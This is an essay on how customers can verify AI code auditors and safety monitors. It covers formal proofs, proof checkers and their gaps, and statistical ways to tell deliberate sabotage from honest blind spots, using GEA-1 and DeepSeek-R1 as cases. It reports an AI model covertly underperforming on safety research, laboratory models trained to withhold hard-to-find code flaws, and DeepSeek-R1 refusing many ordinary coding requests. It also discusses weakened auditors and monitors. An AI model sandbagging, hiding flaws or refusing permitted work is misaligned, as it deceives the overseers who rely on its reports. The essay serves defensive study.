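A customer doesn't need to trust an auditor that supplies evidence for its verdict. For a reported flaw, the evidence can be an input that makes the program crash, as DARPA's contest required. *OpenAnt* (2026) presents an open-source tool that uses language models to look for vulnerabilities and then tries to exploit the ones it finds. On widely used projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress, this approach substantially reduced false alarms and still found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

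This kind of evidence doesn't help against a weakened auditor, which causes harm by leaving flaws unreported. A clean verdict is a claim about every input the program could receive. No number of examples can establish that, so the customer needs a proof.

Such proofs can be short. Suppose a model answers that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, meaning that no larger number divides both. It can add this line:

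3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The customer only has to check the arithmetic and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small language model to answer such questions and prove its answers. The model sometimes fails to prove a right answer, but it can't prove a wrong one, even on an input chosen by a saboteur.

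Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving which model gave an answer, not whether the answer is correct. The provider commits to a model, then attaches a cryptographic proof to each response showing that this model produced it. Customers could use these proofs to detect whether someone had secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the response in transit. People who rent an auditor could therefore check its identity without relying on tamper-proof chips. But if the provider committed to a weakened auditor, the proofs would still be valid and wouldn't reveal the weakness.

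### Proof-carrying code

In the mid-1990s George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to run a stranger's program safely, which they called proof-carrying code. The stranger supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. It works in four steps:

1. The recipient publishes the rules, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
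2. The supplier writes the program and a proof that it follows them.
3. The recipient's software works out from the program itself exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A proof checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.

For example, suppose a program stores ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and must never try to read an item outside that range. If it chooses the item by dividing a positive whole number by 10 and taking the remainder, a one-line proof covers infinitely many inputs, because the remainder is always between 0 and 9.

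An intruder who alters the program on its way to the recipient gains very little. The recipient rejects the altered program unless the proof is still valid for it, in which case the altered program also meets the rules.

The recipient has to trust the checker, but not the supplier. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be a small program that experts examine closely. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

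The same applies if the model is sabotaged. A weakened auditor can pass flawed code by reporting that it found no problems, but it can't prove a false statement to a sound checker. The worst it can do is fail to produce a proof. The customer will notice that, and somebody can investigate or give the code to another auditor.

Proof checkers can now handle proofs far too long for anyone to read. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. This proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it.

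### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, formal proofs about software took experts years, so few projects had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem applied such proofs to 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. All 123 came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests important open-source software with fuzzers.

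Each of these tests sends arbitrary data into one part of a library, called an entry point, and checks for a crash. Passing a test shows only that the program didn't crash on the inputs tried. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement to prove, namely that the program won't crash on any input.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what Claude proved. For 239 entry points and any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without any of the following:

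- a crash
- a memory-safety error, such as reading or writing outside the memory it should use
- a failed assertion, which is a check that the programmers wrote into the code themselves

There are more than 10^150,000,000 different inputs of up to that size, so no amount of testing could cover them.

The work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or roughly 750,000 lines for each entry point. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the original tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One error, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of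 its allotted memory.

The proofs concern the compiled program instead of the source code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them. The security company Zellic has done similar work for x86, the processor type used in most servers and many personal computers. Leip (2026) gives the same reason for working on compiled programs in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and adds that one method then covers many programming languages and compilers.

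These proofs would not have exposed Ken Thompson's backdoor, because his altered login program accepted an extra password but didn't crash. To catch it, someone would have had to state and prove that the compiled program accepts only the right passwords.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that it didn't have to change, so outsiders can run the checker themselves. It is also publishing the statements that Claude could not prove. A program with an unproved statement isn't necessarily flawed, but its users know that nobody has proved it sound.

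### Wrong or incomplete specifications

A proof establishes only what its specification states, and most software has no complete specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe one of the company's products in formal logic and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but point out that it doesn't show the product is now correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove.

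The compression library lean-zip shows how a proof can leave a gap. The library has a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. The blog kirancodes.me describes a weekend test in which a Claude agent ran the library 105 million times with standard tools for finding errors. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find two bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, because nobody had written a specification for that part. The theorem covers data that the library compressed itself, but an attacker can send a file that no legitimate compressor would produce.

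Sometimes the proofs cover only parts of a system. In October 2025, two companies announced that they would verify the core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong properties for certain parts, but the system still had a bug. A buyer who saw only the words "formally verified" could easily have assumed that more had been proven.

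Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which are especially easy to leave out of a specification. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should behave, such as that one customer must not see another's invoices. It seldom causes a crash, so a proof that the program never crashes usually doesn't rule it out. Evidence for a reported logic bug is also harder to judge, because somebody has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong.

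A saboteur could exploit this by weakening the specification instead of the auditor. If the auditor's supplier also decides what to prove, it can omit one property and provide genuine proofs of all the others. Similarly, Dual EC passed its laboratory tests because the backdoor was in the standard.

Customers are still better off than if they had to trust the auditor. A specification is usually much shorter than a proof and far easier to read than a model's weights, and people who don't trust the supplier can write their own. Customers should also check that the proof applies to the exact file they will run.

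### Errors in the checker and the layers below it

If the proof checker has an error, it may accept a proof of a false statement. The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep a public list of past errors that could have allowed this. A sabotaged auditor would have good reason to look for such an error, and if it can write millions of lines of proof, it might be able to exploit the error where no reader would notice.

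The best protection is to run the same proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. Whether each step of a proof follows the rules is an exact question, so if two checkers disagree, at least one of them has an error. Comparing two AI auditors is much less reliable because they often disagree for innocent reasons.

A customer has to trust more than the checker. The second bug in lean-zip was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The blog jmason.ie (2026) quotes the tester's explanation that the whole proof assumes the runtime is correct. The bug allowed a program to write past the end of its memory, the kind of flaw that people hope proofs will rule out.

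Cryptographic software has had the same problem. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in a bitter dispute with the company Cryspen, describes an error in a low-level component of Cryspen's formally verified library that made the library produce wrong results. Symbolic Software considers it "technically accurate and practically misleading" to blame only the component, since users got the wrong results either way. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the firm says it published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's software, and that Cryspen replied with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. This account may be one-sided given the dispute, but the technical point doesn't depend on how either firm behaved.

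Anthropic and Theorem's proofs also depend on a simplified description of the computer. They assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a program that does one thing at a time, and a particular model of how Linux responds. A program could still fail on a machine that behaves differently.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A customer should therefore ask the supplier for the exact statement it proved and a list of every assumption behind the proof.

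### Safety monitors

Proofs are least useful for safety monitors, because nobody has a formal definition of "unsafe". The same command to delete a folder can be helpful or very harmful, depending on whether the user wanted the folder gone. Anthropic's monitor has to infer from ordinary conversation whether the user authorised the action. A proof checker can't confirm that judgement until somebody defines "authorised" in formal logic, and people who read the same messages often disagree about what the user authorised.

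Some narrow rules are exact enough for an operating system to enforce without any AI, such as a rule that an agent may not change files outside one folder or send data to an unlisted address. It makes sense to enforce rules this way wherever possible, because a weakened monitor then can't let violations through. Monitors are needed mainly for actions that no such rule covers.

Even a correct warning from a monitor can be hard to demonstrate. A code reviewer can back up its report by crashing a test copy of the program, but nobody wants to confirm that a command is dangerous by running it on a real system. An isolated copy of the system would show which files the command deletes, but not whether the user wanted to keep them.

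## Telling deliberate weakening from ordinary error

If a second auditor or a failed proof reveals that an auditing tool always misses one kind of flaw, that doesn't show that anyone put the blind spot there deliberately. Tools that nobody has tampered with also have many blind spots, and a careful saboteur would choose one that looks like a mistake.

### Blind spots in honest auditors

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, a paper from Airbnb, reports some misses that look suspicious, although its engineers had no reason to think that anyone had sabotaged the models they tested. In three cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 opened the file that contained a well-known unsafe way of loading data, which can let an attacker run their own code, and reported nothing. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reliably found the same mistake.

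Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, approved 12 of 40 flawed code changes without opening any files. These were mostly tiny edits, such as a one-line change to a setting. According to the engineers, access-control flaws most often slip in unnoticed through such edits, so this blind spot would be very useful to a saboteur.

The models probably missed flaws because Airbnb instructed them to consider only problems that the code change introduced, and to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 18 to 37 per cent when the engineers had it search existing code instead, which made it read more files. Somebody at Airbnb chose those instructions knowing that they would cause some misses, so a deliberate decision to accept misses isn't necessarily sabotage.

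Conventional scanners also miss flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), the widely used scanner CodeQL caught none of 90 flaws that the researchers had formally proved to be real. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) examined 15 AI-written programs that two other scanners had passed and judged 14 of them vulnerable to cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in a visitor's browser.

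Deliberate misses can look like ordinary errors if a model withholds only the flaws an honest auditor would be most likely to miss. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes laboratory models trained to do this by withholding only hard-to-find code flaws.

### How far a blind spot shifts the odds

Suppose 1 auditor in 1,000 is sabotaged, and an investigator finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if the auditor is sabotaged than if it is honest. The chance that this auditor is sabotaged is still only about 9 per cent.

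To see why, imagine 100,000 auditors, of which 100 are sabotaged and 99,900 are honest. If the evidence appears in all 100 sabotaged auditors, it also appears in 1 per cent of the honest ones, which is 999. Only 100 of the 1,099 suspicious auditors are sabotaged:

100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 0.09

A cautious buyer might well drop an auditor over a 9 per cent chance of sabotage, but accusing the maker on that basis would be unfair. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the chance to about 91 per cent.

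The starting figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. The same evidence gives a 50 per cent chance of sabotage if 1 auditor in 100 is sabotaged, but a 0.1 per cent chance if 1 in 100,000 is. An auditor that guards thousands of companies warrants a higher starting figure than an obscure one, because it is a better target.

Misses of the same kind of flaw tend to occur together, as GPT-5.5's did, so repeated misses are not separate pieces of evidence. The earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 for three misses in a row by an honest auditor holds only if the misses are independent.

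Suppose 5 per cent of unsabotaged auditing tools happen to miss the flaw in question every time. A perfect record of misses is then at most 20 times as likely from a sabotaged tool as from an unsabotaged one (1 / 0.05). That raises a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage to about 2 per cent. Further tests can confirm that the tool misses the flaw, but they can't raise the chance of sabotage any higher.

To do better, an investigator has to show that the blind spot is rare among honest auditors. By the rule of 3/*n*, justifying the factor of 100 would require checking 300 independent honest auditors and finding that none has the blind spot, but that many may not exist.

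Finding a trigger doesn't settle the matter either, because honest training can produce natural trojans.

### A blind test of sabotaged research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell sabotage from honest error. One researcher ran 10 AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five investigators examined the cases, knowing that each had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes per case and the full record of the work, and they could use AI models and run their own experiments.

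The investigators' median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54 per cent for the sabotaged cases and 40 per cent for the honest ones. If every estimate of at least 54 per cent had counted as an accusation, they would have accused 51 per cent of the sabotaged cases and 31 per cent of the honest ones, so a sabotaged case was only about 1.6 times as likely to be accused. At these rates, if 1 case in 100 were sabotaged, fewer than 2 per cent of the accusations would be correct.

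Deliberate weakening was hard to identify partly because honest research also contains errors, dead ends and questionable choices. Surprising results were poor evidence of it, because researchers who tried to predict the outcomes of six of the experiments got only about 40 per cent of the answers fully right.

The saboteur could also partly predict which attacks would work best. Neither people nor AI models identified any of the planted flaws, even partially, in the cases the saboteur expected to be hardest to audit.

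The exact figures may not carry over to AI auditors. There was only one saboteur, who already knew the honest results, and judging a research project is different from judging a code reviewer.

### GEA-1: evidence from structure

The investigation of GEA-1, a cipher for data connections on 2G mobile phones, produced much stronger evidence. Experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the cipher in 1998, and its specification stayed secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, obtained the specification from an anonymous source and confirmed that it worked with commercial phones.

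The GEA-1 cipher has a 64-bit key, so trying every key should take up to 2^64 attempts. The cipher scrambles the key with public values and uses the result to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. The registers then produce the stream of bits used to encrypt the message.

Registers A and C hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2^64 possible combinations of starting values, but Beierle and colleagues found only 2^40. Each register can take its full range of values on its own, so checking them one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong.

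An eavesdropper can therefore try all 2^40 combinations of A and C and look up the matching contents of B in a table prepared in advance. GEA-1 gives only about 40 bits of security, so breaking it takes about 17 million times less work than its key length suggests. The researchers' program broke it in 25 minutes on average, using four server processors.

They then estimated how often this would happen by accident. They generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C, filled them in the same way, and measured how many bits each pair lost:

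| Bits lost | Random pairs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 998,027 |
| 5 | 1,490 |
| 6 | 366 |
| 7 | 86 |
| 8 | 26 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

GEA-1 loses 24 bits. By the rule of 3/*n*, a million trials without such a case show only that its chance is below about 3 in a million. But each additional lost bit makes a pair roughly four times rarer. If that pattern continues from 9 bits, where the chance is 5 in a million, to 24 bits, the chance falls to about 1 in 200 trillion (5 in a million divided by 4^15).

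Christof Beierle gave a similar estimate in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). He compared the odds to getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, which is about 1 in 196 trillion with 49 numbers to choose from.

This calculation rules out bad luck with randomly chosen registers, but not a designer who followed a fixed rule without realising what it would do. However, ETSI's own report on the design required the cipher to be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, which gave the designers a reason to weaken it.

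French rules from 1998 also relaxed some controls on ciphers breakable in 2^40 attempts, which matches GEA-1 exactly. Leurent (2022), in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, says that France allowed the export of such ciphers, but in the 2021 paper he and his colleagues say that the exemption covered use and import, not export. The match therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the designers had this rule in mind.

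An ETSI spokesperson then said that "we followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*. This largely confirmed that the weakening was deliberate, although ETSI presents it as compliance with the law.

GEA-2, which followed about a year later, also has a 64-bit key. Beierle and colleagues broke it with about 2^45 steps, although an eavesdropper would need to know much more of the cipher's output than with GEA-1. They found no improbable structure like GEA-1's and concluded that GEA-2 was probably just a poor design. The severity of a weakness can therefore be a bad guide to whether it was deliberate.

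An investigator could try the same approach on an AI auditor by training many auditors of the same design, with different random choices and no deliberate weakening, and counting how many develop the blind spot. This might be practical for a small code classifier, but training even a hundred large language models costs far more than generating a million pairs of registers. The investigator would also need unpoisoned training data, because poisoned data could reproduce the blind spot every time.

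### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A more recent case raises the same question about intent, though it involves a language model that writes code rather than reviews it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

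CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the client. For example, the instructions might say that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which had no bearing on the task. The company tried each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the security of the answers. Checked against a person's grades for 85 of them, this second model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

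Vulnerable code appeared in 19 per cent of the answers when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2 per cent when the added words placed the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though its figures give 43 per cent. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 vulnerable programs. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. With 121 descriptions, a few such gaps are likely even if the wording has no effect. The stronger evidence is that several of the significant results involved politically sensitive subjects, since chance wouldn't make them more common there.

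DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the program in detail and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. They suggest that its training affected how it treats these subjects, but they are not evidence that anyone wanted it to write insecure code.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply with a Chinese law requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model could then have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and this association could have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of unintended effect emergent misalignment.

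That explanation seems more plausible than a backdoor. Nearly three quarters of the answers for the client in Tibet had no serious vulnerability, so an attacker could not have relied on the effect.

CrowdStrike sells security products, including on the page that carries the report, so it stands to gain if companies worry about AI-written code. But it published its method and argued against the most alarming interpretation. The model's weights are public, so others can repeat the test.

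The *SecDrift* experiment is related to CrowdStrike's but doesn't replicate it, because *SecDrift* used no political words. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran asked several models, including DeepSeek-R1, for code, using prompts that either mentioned an industry, such as nuclear power or healthcare, or didn't. Scanners flagged 14.0 per cent of the programs when the prompt mentioned no industry and 11.4 per cent when it did, not a significant difference. Mentioning an industry may therefore have little effect by itself, though the scanners missed many flaws.

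### Other signs of intent

An unexplained design choice is more suspicious when the designer had an easy, safer alternative. Randomly chosen registers would almost certainly have made GEA-1 stronger, and a public seed would have cleared Dual EC of suspicion. A documented reason makes a choice less suspicious. Airbnb's instructions explain much of Opus 4.7's failure to report flaws, and Airbnb's engineers can change those instructions and see whether the misses stop.

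Asking who benefits is less useful, since nearly every security flaw benefits some attacker. The question is more useful when the beneficiary also made the choice, as the NSA did with Dual EC. GEA-1's weakness could have helped both intelligence agencies and companies that wanted to sell phones abroad. In CASA's *Security With an In-Built Vulnerability*, an interview with two of the researchers, Gregor Leander says he can't rule out that secret service staff worked at ETSI at the time, but that isn't evidence that they did. He adds that nobody knows whether anyone exploited the weakness.

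A refusal to fix a known weakness is suspicious, and so is a series of changes that all help the same attacker. Extended Random, for example, helped anyone who could exploit Dual EC. But a known weakness can also go unfixed through neglect. ETSI barred new phones from supporting GEA-1 in 2013, yet researchers still found it in current Android and Apple phones eight years later, which they blamed on manufacturers not following the standard properly.

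A customer can test a supplier by reporting the blind spot and checking the next version. A quick repair with a credible explanation should lower suspicion. Similar blind spots that keep appearing after each repair should raise it, although some kinds of flaw are hard for language models to detect.

Leaks and insiders have provided the best evidence of intent. Leaked documents exposed the NSA's role in Dual EC and the secret ownership of Crypto AG, and ETSI itself explained the weakness in GEA-1. For an AI auditor, the equivalent evidence would be internal messages, instructions to the people who label training data, or a record of who changed the labels and why. Outsiders with access only to the finished auditor can't see any of these.

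### The public record on sabotaged AI auditors

A news search in early December 2026 found no public case of a deployed AI code reviewer or safety monitor that was proven to have been deliberately weakened. The closest reports were about outsiders fooling sound tools. For example, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a code comment that disrupts AI-assisted malware analysis.

OpenAI has reported that its own models held back on safety research without saying so. According to Shenoy and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were framed as safety research than when they were not. In some records the model stated that it intended to withhold help, but much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded these records and open refusals. This is evidence of covert underperformance in real work, but not that anyone deliberately weakened an auditing tool.

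The lack of a proven case is only slightly reassuring. Researchers did not publish a full analysis of GEA-1 until 23 years after its design, and AI auditors have been in wide use for much less time. If a sabotaged auditor had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed in its first two years, two years without an exposure should barely change anyone's estimate of whether such an auditor exists.
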